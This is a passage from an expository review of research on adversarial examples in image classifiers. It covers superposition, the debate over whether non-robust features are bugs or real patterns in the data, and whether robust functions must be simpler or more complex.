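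They say they could think of no other change that would make the activations easier to rebuild, but adversarial training may lead a network to discard fine detail, so that its activations vary in fewer ways. An autoencoder could then rebuild them more easily even if the remaining features overlapped as much as before.

They also counted how many autoencoder features were active on clean and attacked images. At the last stage, PGD, the multi-step attack, raised the average from 126 to 351, while the one-step attack raised it only to 128. The PGD result fits the idea that attacks work by activating many features slightly. However, they did not report a count for images with random noise of the same size, so some of the rise under PGD might be a general response to unfamiliar inputs.

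Gorton and Lewis could not test whether reducing superposition would make ResNet18 more robust, because no one has a way to set the amount of superposition in a real model. They acknowledge this gap, which is the largest in their evidence. They conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and perhaps the main one, but they cannot say how much of the fragility it causes.

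### Which features adversarial training drops

Adversarial training could reduce interference by rearranging the features or by storing fewer of them. Elimadi (2026) argues that it stores fewer, in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, an August 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher. The experiments use the same 100 features and 20 dimensions, and count a feature as dropped if its column in W has a length below 0.01. Adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones at four sparsity levels, which Elimadi chose because the difference was consistent there. Elimadi reports that both kinds of network dropped most features at lower sparsity and kept them all at higher sparsity.

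To identify the dropped features, Elimadi labelled 30 features robust and multiplied their values by 6.0, and labelled the other 70 non-robust and multiplied theirs by 0.2. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels. The ordinary networks dropped none at the two highest levels. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training discards non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and therefore reduces superposition.

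The settings make this result almost inevitable. The networks minimize squared error, and the robust features are 30 times as large as the weak ones, so getting a robust feature completely wrong adds 900 times as much error. At the highest sparsity level, ignoring all 70 weak features adds about 0.25 to the squared error of an average example, while missing a single robust feature adds about 32.

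The attack's size also matters. It is a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4 depending on sparsity. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attacker could erase every weak feature present in a typical example with about half the permitted change. A strong feature is at least 4.7 when present, so no permitted attack can erase one. Changing a feature that the network ignores has no effect on the output, so dropping the weak features removes 70 of the 100 features an attacker could exploit while barely hurting performance.

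Small size relative to the attack is a reasonable stand-in for fragility. In Ilyas and colleagues' Gaussian model, too, a coordinate is fragile when the attacker can move it further than the distance between the classes. Elimadi's experiment shows that adversarial training makes a network discard features that are weak compared with the attack, even when ordinary training would keep them. It cannot show that networks give up predictive patterns, because Ilyas and colleagues' non-robust features also predict a label, and a copying task has no labels. Features with a range of sizes would make a better test, because the cut-off size for discarding them should then move as the attack grows.

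Elimadi also reports that the dropped features interfered more than the ones the networks kept. This is hard to interpret because the calculation first rescales every feature's vector to the same length. A dropped feature's vector has a length near zero, so its direction may be mostly an accident of training.

### Attacks that follow the overlaps

A classification task tests more directly whether attackers exploit overlaps. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) divided the inputs of a small network into k groups, one per class, and trained it to identify the group with the largest sum. The network had to compress the inputs into m dimensions. Because the correct answer can be calculated from the inputs, the researchers could count as adversarial only those attacks that changed the network's answer but not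 the correct one.

In their linear version, the best ℓ2 attack for moving an input from class j to class k has a simple form:

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

W is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_j and w_k are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. For example, let class 1 have the direction (1, 0), class 2 (0, 1) and class 3 (1, −1)/√2. An attack that turns class 1 into class 2 changes the evidence for each class in proportion to the overlap between that class's direction and (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The overlap is −1 for class 1, +1 for class 2 and about −1.4 for class 3. The evidence for class 3 therefore changes the most, even though class 3 is neither the original class nor the target. If class 3 had the direction (1, 1)/√2 instead, the attack would not change the evidence for it.

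Attacks found by PGD matched the formula closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. That agreement is less impressive than it looks, since PGD follows the gradient and the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. The effect of changing the amount of superposition is more informative. When the network had one dimension per class, it learned class directions at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. As Stevinson and colleagues added classes without adding dimensions, robust accuracy fell:

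| Size of the network's narrow layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Overlaps between features can also explain why attacks transfer between networks. If two networks arrange their features in the same way, apart from a rotation, the same attack is best against both. With 7 classes in 2 dimensions, independently trained networks arranged their features differently when the inputs were uncorrelated, and only 18% of attacks transferred. When strong correlations across all the classes forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 94% transferred. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to fragile patterns that networks learn from the same data. In this account, the data still matters because its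 correlations determine which features overlap, but the features need not be fragile on their own.

The evidence from photographs is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer just before the output of a CIFAR-10 classifier and varied its width. With 2 dimensions for the ten classes, accuracy was 57.6% on clean images and 11.5% under an ℓ∞ attack of 2/255. With 10 dimensions, enough to give every class its own, the figures were 89.1% and 13.8%. They point out that accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose along with clean accuracy, so limited capacity alone does not explain the vulnerability to attacks. But giving the class directions more room barely improved accuracy under attack. In an earlier version of the experiment, which trained the narrow layer on top of a frozen network, robustness relative to clean accuracy did fall as the layer got narrower.

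A supporter could reply that the earlier layers still hold features in superposition, which an attacker can exploit. Stevinson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks act through such features. They took images that had fooled a CLIP image model and replaced one layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. The model still got at least 89% of the images wrong, so the autoencoder's features carried most of what made the attacks work.

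Superposition can't be the whole explanation. The classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s described earlier has no hidden neurons for features to share, and it is extremely fragile. Stevinson and colleagues give another example, a fragile network that adds two numbers and returns the remainder after division by a fixed number P. It uses sines and cosines at a few frequencies, which it stores at right angles. They understood this method well enough to build an attack by hand from waves at those frequencies, and it succeeded with a perturbation of length 0.22, compared with 0.17 for PGD.

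### Robust networks that gain features

If interference makes networks fragile, adversarial training should reduce superposition everywhere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this prediction and found that it often fails. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and compute each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation. They then calculate an effective number of features:

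F = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

Four features with equal shares of the activation give F = 4, but if one feature accounts for 97% and the others for 1% each, F is only about 1.2. Their measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons.

They adversarially trained networks of several designs and sizes on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. With two classes to separate, adversarial training increased the effective number of features by up to a factor of two. With ten classes, the number fell by as much as 60%. The change also depended on the network's capacity. Single-layer networks with 8 neurons lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half their features and late layers gained up to four times as many, but the late gains disappeared when they cut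 the network to a quarter of its width.

Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training adds features when a network has spare capacity and removes them when it does not. This contradicts any general claim that robustness requires fewer features, including Elimadi's explanation, but it is easier to reconcile with the experiments themselves. A toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions is short of capacity by design, and a ResNet18 sorting ImageNet photographs into a thousand classes may be short of it too. Under Bereska and colleagues' rule, both should lose features.

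More features also do not always mean more interference. A layer of 512 neurons that goes from 100 effective features to 200 can still keep them all at right angles. The expansion is therefore evidence against the idea that adversarial training always removes features. It is only weak evidence against the idea that interference causes fragility, unless the features outnumber the neurons. Bereska and colleagues warn that their feature counts depend on the autoencoder's settings and are more reliable for comparisons than as absolute numbers. They also found patterns that their account does not explain, such as networks that gained features under mild adversarial training and lost them under stronger training.

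### More features than neurons

If superposition is common, a network's neuron count is a poor measure of how many parts it has. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, Bereska and colleagues counted 5,600 effective features, roughly ten times the number of neurons. A network like this has many internal parts, so the second step of the hopeful argument fails if "simple" means having few parts. The third step could still hold for individual features, but not for individual neurons, because each neuron takes part in many features.

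Interference alone gives no reason to expect the features to be intelligible. The whisker example works equally well if the 101 features are faint regularities in the pixels that no one has named. The best evidence that features are intelligible comes from inspecting the ones autoencoders find. Bereska and colleagues cite work that extracted millions of interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. But autoencoders can also produce features that play no part in a network's computation.

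Someone could know what every feature in a network means and still be unable to predict which perturbation will fool it, because that depends on how the features overlap. Even with 100 features, there are 4,950 pairs to check for overlap.

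## Whether non-robust features are real patterns in the data

Overlapping features could make a network fragile even if the perturbations that fool it matched nothing in real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues claim that the perturbations do match something, because a new network trained on perturbed images with wrong labels can learn to recognize ordinary photographs. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) presented six comments on their paper, with replies, three months after it came out. Several commenters asked what the new network was learning from, though none disputed that the experiment works.

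### Visible information in the perturbations

An attack changes every feature the network uses, including those people can see. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, the original team, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), explained the problem using a single feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Suppose an attacker can move it by 0.1 and the new labels are random. Half the images labelled "cat" show cats, whose value the attack raises to 1.1, and half show dogs, whose value it raises to −0.9. The average is 0.1 for the label "cat" and −0.1 for "dog". A linear classifier trained on these images would give the feature a small positive weight. With no other features, it would sort unaltered cats and dogs perfectly.

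Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that on the randomly relabelled images, robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy.

Goh found no leakage when the new labels followed a fixed rule, so that version of the experiment is the main evidence for non-robust features. The results with random labels are more striking but provide much weaker support.

### Building a fragile feature from faint hints

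In a separate comment, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, asked what such a feature might look like. He considered linear features, which are weighted sums of the pixel values. If a is the list of weights and σ is the standard deviation of the total, then under an ℓ2 attack

robust usefulness = E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖ / σ

The first term is the feature's correlation with the label, and the second is the most an attacker can subtract from it. A feature is fragile if its total varies little across images compared with the length of its weight vector, because a small perturbation can then change the total as much as a large difference between images would.

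Goh split the images of trucks and frogs in CIFAR-10 into uncorrelated patterns, from coarse to fine, and plotted the usefulness and robustness of each. The finer patterns were less robust but also less useful, so no single pattern was clearly both useful and non-robust.

Many fragile patterns can add up to a feature that is useful but non-robust. Take 100 uncorrelated patterns, each with weights of length 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a usefulness of 0.05. Adding them multiplies the usefulness by √100, to 0.5. The length of the weights and the standard deviation also grow tenfold, so their ratio stays the same. With ε = 0.5, an attacker can reduce the usefulness by 0.5 × 1/0.5 = 1, which leaves a robust usefulness of −0.5. The sum is therefore useful and non-robust, as in the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, and each pattern in it is a small but real difference between pictures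 of trucks and pictures of frogs.

Goh's other construction is the mixture of a visible, useful pattern and a fragile, useless one described earlier. He pointed out that the fixed-rule experiment can be used to distinguish the two constructions, although the definition cannot. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the field needed a better definition of a feature.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

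In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that a perturbation can fool a network without containing a predictive pattern. His attack raises the target network's confidence in the wrong class while keeping a group of separately trained copies confident in the right one. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, new networks learned almost nothing from these perturbations. Nakkiran also made an artificial dataset of squares on which an ordinary network becomes vulnerable only if some labels are wrong or it overfits.

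Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that adversarial examples cannot be bugs or that the dataset alone causes them. Useful fragile patterns may exist in the data without every kind of network learning them, and overfitting can also cause fragility. They had claimed that fixing such bugs would not be enough, because a network with no bugs could still rely on fragile patterns. They also added Nakkiran's perturbations to their graph of how well perturbations transfer and how much networks learn from them, and the new point fell on the existing trend.

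This reply weakens the claim in the original paper's title, but not the paper's main experiment. Nakkiran had to add a second goal to the attack to get perturbations from which a model learns nothing, while a model can learn a good deal from those the ordinary attack produces on the same task. So bugs exist, but a standard attack with a fairly large budget doesn't usually find them.

The transfer of adversarial examples between networks is weaker evidence alone, because networks might make the same mistakes for other reasons, such as having similar arrangements of overlapping features, as in Stevinson and colleagues' toy networks.

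### Whether the new network only copies the old one

Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network was learning information that had passed from the first network into the training set. He showed that networks could learn from other kinds of wrongly labelled data. In one experiment, a network learned something about handwritten digits from pictures of clothing that another network had labelled.

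Engstrom and colleagues accepted this description but thought it supported their view. A mediocre network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse in a field "frog". A new network trained on that label would learn the same association and classify some real frogs correctly. This association is a feature the second network learns from the first, and it helps only because frogs often do appear against green. If the first network's features were just chance patterns in its training data, the second would learn those patterns and fail on new photographs.

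They also rejected a comparison with linear models. Anyone can reconstruct a linear model from its outputs on a few more points than it has dimensions. Deep networks are much more flexible, and other researchers had failed to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its outputs on random noise.

The reply is convincing up to a point, but perhaps only a similar network trained in a similar way could extract the pattern.

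One comment offered evidence that doesn't require a first network. It reported that networks could still learn to classify photographs after everything but the fine detail was removed. No attack had added anything to these images, so fine detail that people hardly notice does carry information about the class. This doesn't establish that attacks exploit the same detail.

### Networks that learn without labels

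Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether other training methods could use the patterns. (They are a different group from the authors of *Feature Averaging*.) Besides ordinary supervised training, which uses labels, they tried three methods that learn from images alone:

- Contrastive learning alters each picture in two ways, by cropping or recolouring it for example, and trains the network to give both versions similar internal values and other pictures different ones.
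- Masked image modelling hides patches of a picture and trains the network to fill them in.
- Diffusion training adds noise to a picture and trains the network to remove it.

Li and colleagues made one CIFAR-10 training set with a robust network's features and another with an ordinary network's, roughly following the filtering method of Ilyas and colleagues. They trained a network on each set with each training method, froze it, and trained a linear classifier on its internal values. They then divided the classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images by the accuracy the same training method reached with ordinary photographs. A score of 1 means that training on the filtered images gave the same accuracy as training on the ordinary ones.

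Li and colleagues measured whether a feature is truly useful by its worst score over the four methods. Robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, non-robust features scored 0.645 with supervised training but only 0.141 with diffusion. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training, and compared these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that an attacker plants in training images so that a network will associate it with a label.

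The comparison between non-robust features and backdoors is too strong. A backdoor predicts the label only in images where someone has planted the mark, whereas networks that learn non-robust features classify unaltered photographs accurately.

The test also puts non-robust features at a disadvantage. In the non-robust set, a typical image clearly shows a dog but contains a faint "ship" pattern and is labeled "ship". A method that fills in missing patches never sees that label, and its training favors learning about the dog. The linear classifier must then predict "ship" from a description of a dog. In the robust set, the visible content matches the label, so ignoring faint patterns lowers a method's score very little. The low scores might therefore mean only that these methods learn what is most visible.

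An additional experiment answers part of this objection. Li and colleagues extracted fragile patterns from networks trained without labels and put them into images that began as random noise, so there was no dog to compete with the pattern. They then trained new networks on these images and measured accuracy on real test photographs, where guessing would get 10%:

| Network that supplied the patterns | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
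|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Each method learned the most from its own kind of pattern. The first row is the hardest to dismiss, because contrastive learning reached 60.0% on images from which supervised training, even with labels, got only 18.7%. Different training methods evidently pick up different fragile patterns, but the 60.0% also shows that the patterns predict something about real photographs. I think it is fair to call such a pattern a "shortcut of one training method" if that means other methods rarely use it, but not if it means the pattern is absent from the data.

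Adversarial examples likewise transferred well between three supervised designs and poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same. Attacks can still transfer between training methods to some extent, however. Attacks that maximized the contrastive loss lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 78.5% on unaltered images to 70.3%. When Li and colleagues simplified the attack so that it only pushed an image's internal values away from their original position, accuracy fell to 33.2%. An attack aimed directly at the classification reduced accuracy to 0.8%.

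Li and colleagues also questioned the original theory's account of robust features. A supervised network trained on their filtered images had only 3.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a collection of strong attacks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The worst of the other methods had 0.23%. They concluded that the data cannot be the only source of fragility, which the original team had already conceded.

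Crawford and colleagues think that networks trained on filtered images go back to using fragile patterns. To check this, they used one such network to filter another training set. The resulting images looked like the random pictures they started from, as images filtered through an ordinary network do. Images filtered through a robust network had looked more like their labeled class.

### Fragile patterns as parts of visible things

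A pattern that looks like noise in a perturbation might come from something people recognize. In the preprint *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) proposed that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of visible features, such as the texture of a dog's nose, rather than to accidents of the dataset that have nothing to do with the dog's appearance.

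To test whether the two kinds of feature are separate, they took networks trained on the two relabelled sets, which should depend on fragile features. They tested these networks on images filtered through a robust network, in which only robust features should predict the label. If the two kinds were separate, the networks should do no better than chance. The network trained on the fixed-rule set should do even worse, since it has learned to associate the visible features with the wrong labels.

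On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, the network trained on the randomly labelled set scored between 21% and 23%, depending on how robust the filter was, and the network trained on the fixed-rule set scored between 11% and 14%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is about 11%, the randomly labelled set gave 24% to 31% and the fixed-rule set gave 22% to 24%.

Leakage could account for the random-label results, so the fixed-rule results matter more. They are barely above chance on CIFAR-10 but about twice chance on the ImageNet images. Springer and colleagues treat them as a minimum, because the visible features were working against the network. The filter is the weak point, because if filtered images still contain fragile patterns, as Crawford and colleagues argue, the network may have used those directly. Crawford and colleagues also cite this study as evidence that robust features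 are partly built from fragile ones. The two groups therefore agree that the features are hard to separate, although that doesn't prove that any particular fragile pattern is part of a robust feature such as a nose.

Springer and colleagues also found that networks share some features more than others. An ordinary network correctly classified 58.3% of test images that had been filtered through another ordinary network. Its accuracy was 79.9% when the filter was a very slightly robust network, trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1/16, but only 56.3% when the budget was 1. Targeted attacks, which are designed to produce a particular wrong label, also transferred far better when made on a slightly robust network. This suggests that an ordinary network's most fragile features are partly specific to it, while slightly more robust ones are common to many networks and so more likely to come from the data.

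If this is right, fragile features are less strange than perturbations make them look. A perturbation alters a feature with the smallest possible change to the input, and that change may look nothing like what normally activates the feature. A person might therefore recognize what normally activates it, such as a nose, even if they would never recognize the perturbation.

### Separating bugs from features in ordinary attacks

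Nakkiran made bugs on purpose. In their January 2026 preprint, Crawford and colleagues estimated how often standard attacks produce them by accident. They call an attack an "adversarial bug" if it works without adding or removing any predictive pattern, and they measure this as follows:

1. Train four copies of the attacked network from different random starting points, and average the probabilities they give to each class.
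2. Compare the average for the original image with the average for the attacked one, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.
3. Divide by the typical distance between unaltered images of the original class and unaltered images of the new class.

A score near 1 means that the attack changes the copies' response as much as replacing the image with a real picture of the new class would. A score near 0 means that the attack barely changes their response, so it has probably exploited a flaw specific to one network. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10. The middle column is for networks trained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for parameters that keep the loss low even when they are changed slightly.

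| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

For the ordinary network, most successful attacks at the smallest budget were bugs, and almost none were at 8/255. These shares depend on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.01, only 23.1% of attacks at 1/255 would count as bugs. The attack also always takes a hundred steps, even when fewer would suffice, so at large budgets it may move an image past a nearby blind spot to a region where the copies agree.

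The high shares for the adversarially trained network count only attacks that succeeded, and a fair number of those were bugs. At 8/255 the network still classified 61.6% of the images correctly, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary network, so far fewer attacks succeeded against it.

The SAM results are the best reason to think there are two separate weaknesses. SAM sharply reduced the share of bugs, but the smallest change that altered the shared features averaged 0.013 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, the same as with ordinary training. Adversarial training raised that average to 0.051. SAM seems to remove bugs without making the shared features harder to alter, while adversarial training seems to help with both.

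Small image changes also undid bugs more easily than ordinary adversarial examples. Crawford and colleagues applied small random rotations, crops, flips and colour changes to attacked images. Ordinary adversarial examples, made with a budget of 16/255, kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Images perturbed with Nakkiran's method, which produces bugs, kept theirs only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to their original label.

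The measure detects only agreement between copies. It would count an attack on a real pattern as a bug if only one network happened to learn that pattern. It would also count an attack on a quirk as using a feature if all five networks shared the quirk because of their common design. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may fail for some designs and datasets, and that bugs and features probably lie on a continuum.

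### Patterns that predict but belong to the instrument

The philosopher Cameron Buckner wrote in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) that a pattern can be predictive without being something a scientist should believe in. He argued that the debate had considered only signal and noise and had overlooked artifacts, which come from the way an instrument processes its input. For example, a lens flare in a photograph is useful for prediction because it shows where the light was, but the flare was not in the scene.

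Buckner connected non-robust features to a puzzle from Nelson Goodman. Every emerald observed so far has been green, but also "grue", if grue means green before some future date and blue after it. The evidence fits both descriptions equally well, but we expect the next emerald to be green whatever the date. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped our sense of which things are alike, and that this sense has served us well enough to deserve some trust. A neural network has a different history, so it may learn similarities that were of no use to our ancestors but predict just as well.

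Dismissing a pattern just because people cannot see it would be a mistake. Buckner gives the example of birds with a fourth type of colour receptor, which see vivid contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. Those contrasts are real, and anyone who ignored them would misunderstand the birds' mating displays. But trusting every predictive pattern would be a mistake too, since some will be artefacts, like lens flares in a photograph.

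Buckner proposed three ways to tell real patterns from artifacts. The first is to work out which design choices produce which patterns, as engineers did when they traced a checkerboard texture in generated images to a particular step in the network. The second is to look for the same pattern with very different methods, because an artifact of one method is unlikely to turn up in the others. The third is to change the pattern and see whether anything else in the world changes with it, though he acknowledged that some sciences may have to do without this test.

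The experiment by Li and colleagues is close to the comparison of methods that Buckner had in mind, and non-robust features did poorly on it. This is some evidence that they are artifacts of supervised training, but it is not decisive. A pattern that one method misses can still be real, just as plumage can have colours that a bird sees and a colour-blind person doesn't.

None of the experiments on CIFAR-10 can show whether a non-robust feature comes from the objects photographed or from how the images were collected, but intervention would. Suppose a faint pattern distinguishes photographs of cats. If it comes from the way light scatters off fur, shaving the cat would remove it. If it comes from the cameras or file compression behind most of the cat pictures in the dataset, photographing the same cat with different equipment would remove it. Both kinds of pattern are really in the data, and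 both would help classify test images collected in the same way.

### Evidence about the data and evidence about the network

Adversarial examples would be evidence about the data if the patterns in them still predicted labels after we changed the network's starting weights, architecture and training method. They would also be evidence about cats and dogs themselves if, in addition, the patterns still predicted labels in photographs collected differently. The patterns in ordinary attacks have survived changes of starting weights and architecture, but most do not survive a change of training method. A network that relied on these patterns could compute a very simple function, and people might still not recognize what it responds to. That would count against inferring that people can understand a function because it is simple.

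Adversarial examples would be evidence about the network rather than the data if they worked on only one set of parameters, other networks learned nothing from training on them, and they became rarer when we smoothed the training. Many of the smallest successful attacks fit that description. Such examples would suggest that the network's function has irregularities that no pattern in the photographs requires, which would count against the claim that training arrives at simple functions. We would still have to show that the irregularities make the function longer to describe, because a simple rule that adds up thousands of small effects can also produce surprising answers.

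## Whether a robust function is simpler or more complex

Comparing fragile networks with robust functions that do the same job is one way to find out whether the networks contain needless irregularities. A function's robust accuracy can't exceed its standard accuracy, so by any measure of simplicity, the simplest function with at least 75% robust accuracy can't be simpler than the simplest one with at least 75% standard accuracy.

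If robust networks are simpler than ordinary networks of equal accuracy, then the ordinary ones are more complex than their accuracy requires. If robust functions have to be much more complex, ordinary networks may be fragile because they are simple, though training still might not have found the simplest function. Researchers have found evidence for both possibilities, mostly with different measures of simplicity. The two findings are compatible because a network can be more complex than it needs to be to classify well and still too simple to classify robustly.

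### Tasks on which simple rules cannot be robust

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs tasks that a simple rule can solve but only a more complex rule can solve robustly. In the first task, each input has n coordinates and a label of 1 or −1. Each coordinate independently equals the label with probability 0.51 and the opposite value otherwise. An attacker may change every coordinate by up to 0.5. A simple rule here is a linear classifier, which outputs the sign of a weighted sum of the coordinates.

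Let n = 40,000, and take examples with label 1:

1. The plain sum of the coordinates averages 40,000 × 0.02 = 800, with a standard deviation of about 200. Its sign is right 99.997% of the time.
2. Random noise of up to 0.5 per coordinate adds a standard deviation of only about 58 to the sum, so it does almost no harm.
3. An attacker who subtracts 0.5 from every coordinate lowers the sum by 20,000, and the classifier gets essentially every example wrong.
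4. A classifier that rounds each coordinate to 1 or −1 before adding undoes the attack completely, because 0.5 rounds back to 1 and −1.5 rounds back to −1.

Nakkiran proved that every linear classifier loses a substantial share of its accuracy to this attacker. Those that simply add up some subset of the coordinates also obey

adversarial error + (standard error)^γ ≥ 1

where γ is a positive constant that depends on the attacker's budget. Adding up few coordinates is inaccurate, and adding up many is fragile. In the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues no classifier can escape such a trade-off, but here any classifier that can round escapes it. Nakkiran argues that the trade-off in real networks could likewise come from the limits of the networks, since people seem to recognize photographs both accurately and robustly.

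Rounding adds only a few words to the description of the rule, so in that sense the robust classifier is hardly more complex. Nakkiran thought readers might find the example unsatisfying for this reason and built a second one. The label is g(z), where z is a string of n random bits and g is a function that is extremely hard to compute. The input consists of z and one extra number, ε · g(z). An ordinary classifier uses the extra number and is always correct. An attacker with budget ε can erase that number, and then the classifier has to compute g(z) from z, which takes time exponential in n.

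"Simple" here means quick to compute. But a function g chosen at random is hard enough to compute, and it also makes the robust rule long, because there is usually no shorter way to describe g than to list its 2ⁿ answers. The ordinary classifier doesn't need this list, which has more than a billion entries for 30 bits.

Such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, as Nakkiran acknowledges, and a more realistic g might be hard only for networks of a certain size. The examples prove that robustness can require much more complexity, but they don't show whether it does for photographs.

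### What smooth memorization costs

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound that covers a much wider range of data. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which a function's output changes as its input moves. If L is small, an attacker has to move the input a long way to change the output much. Suppose there are n training examples in d dimensions, with labels that are partly random, and a model with p parameters fits those labels more closely than the true rule does. Then, ignoring logarithmic factors,

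L ≥ c · √(nd/p)

where c depends on how far the model's error is below the noise level. About n parameters are enough to fit n labels somehow, but fitting them with a constant L takes about nd. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, d alone is 3,072.

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are coin flips between 1 and −1:

1. Choose one function with Lipschitz constant L before looking at the data. For many high-dimensional distributions, including Gaussian ones, a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. This property is called isoperimetry. It means that the function can't be near 1 often and near −1 often. At least one of the two has a probability of no more than about exp(−d/L²).
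2. To fit the labels, the function has to take the rarer value on about half the examples. The probability that it fits all of them is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. A model with p parameters can represent only about exp(p) functions that differ noticeably, again ignoring logarithmic factors. For one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L².

The last step only counts functions, so the same argument gives a lower bound on description length. Fewer than 2^(K+1) functions have descriptions of at most K bits, so a smooth function that fits random labels needs a description of roughly nd/L² bits or more. This holds for any network that computes such a function, however large the network is.

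The extra parameters are needed for memorizing the training data, though. Bubeck and Sellke show that about nd parameters are also enough, by placing a small smooth bump at each training example, with its height set by the label. That function is a lookup table, robust at the training examples but useless elsewhere. The theorem does not apply if the labels contain no noise, in which case a small smooth function might classify perfectly. It also doesn't apply to a network that stops training once its error reaches the noise level.

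They compared the law with robust MNIST networks from experiments by Mądry and colleagues, and called the comparison highly speculative. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at roughly 3 million. The law predicts that robustness requires 1 million to 10 million parameters, assuming that digits effectively vary in 15 to 150 dimensions rather than all 784. For ImageNet, they estimated that robust models need 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion.

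The estimate of how many parameters a robust ImageNet network needs depends almost entirely on a guess about the data's dimension. Bubeck and Sellke also cite a published estimate that ImageNet photographs vary in only about 40 dimensions. Multiplying that by 14 million images gives 560 million parameters, a size networks had already reached by 2021 without becoming robust. Bubeck and Sellke warn that such dimension estimates may not suit their theory, because data spread over a smaller region behaves as if it had more dimensions.

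The law's assumption of isoperimetry also matters. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that without it, on the order of n parameters may be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites a bound for general data in a limited region under which L grows only as n^(1/d). For MNIST, n^(1/d) is about 1.01, so the bound barely restricts L. By contrast, *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) proves versions of the original law for data that concentrates less strongly, mixtures of different groups, and dependent samples.

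### Weakening the simplicity bias of CLIP

The theorems say what robust functions would need. Chang and colleagues looked at trained networks instead, by making CLIP models more or less biased towards simple functions and then testing their robustness. Their measure of the bias applies the blending method described earlier to coarse and fine detail separately:

1. Split two pictures into coarse, medium and fine detail, using a Fourier transform, which represents a picture as a sum of waves. Coarse detail is the lowest quarter of the frequency range, and fine detail is the top fifth.
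2. Blend in only one kind of detail at a time, and divide the total movement of the model's output by the size of the change to the picture.
3. Divide the result for coarse detail by the result for fine detail. A higher ratio means a stronger simplicity bias.

Smoothing the activation function of a CLIP model built on ResNet-50 raised the ratio of coarse-detail to fine-detail sensitivity from 1.59 to 2.42. Sensitivity to coarse detail barely changed, from 3.28 to 3.22, while sensitivity to fine detail fell from 2.06 to 1.33. An older measure that doesn't separate the two stayed between 0.31 and 0.32. In a transformer version of CLIP, Chang and colleagues rescaled the layers that normalize activations, which varied the ratio between 2.64 and 3.31.

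After fine-tuning, the models with a weaker simplicity bias, which were more complex in the sense of being relatively more sensitive to fine detail, were better at resisting PGD and similar gradient attacks. The models with a stronger bias did better on shifted data, such as wildlife photographs from other camera locations, and against attacks transferred from other models.

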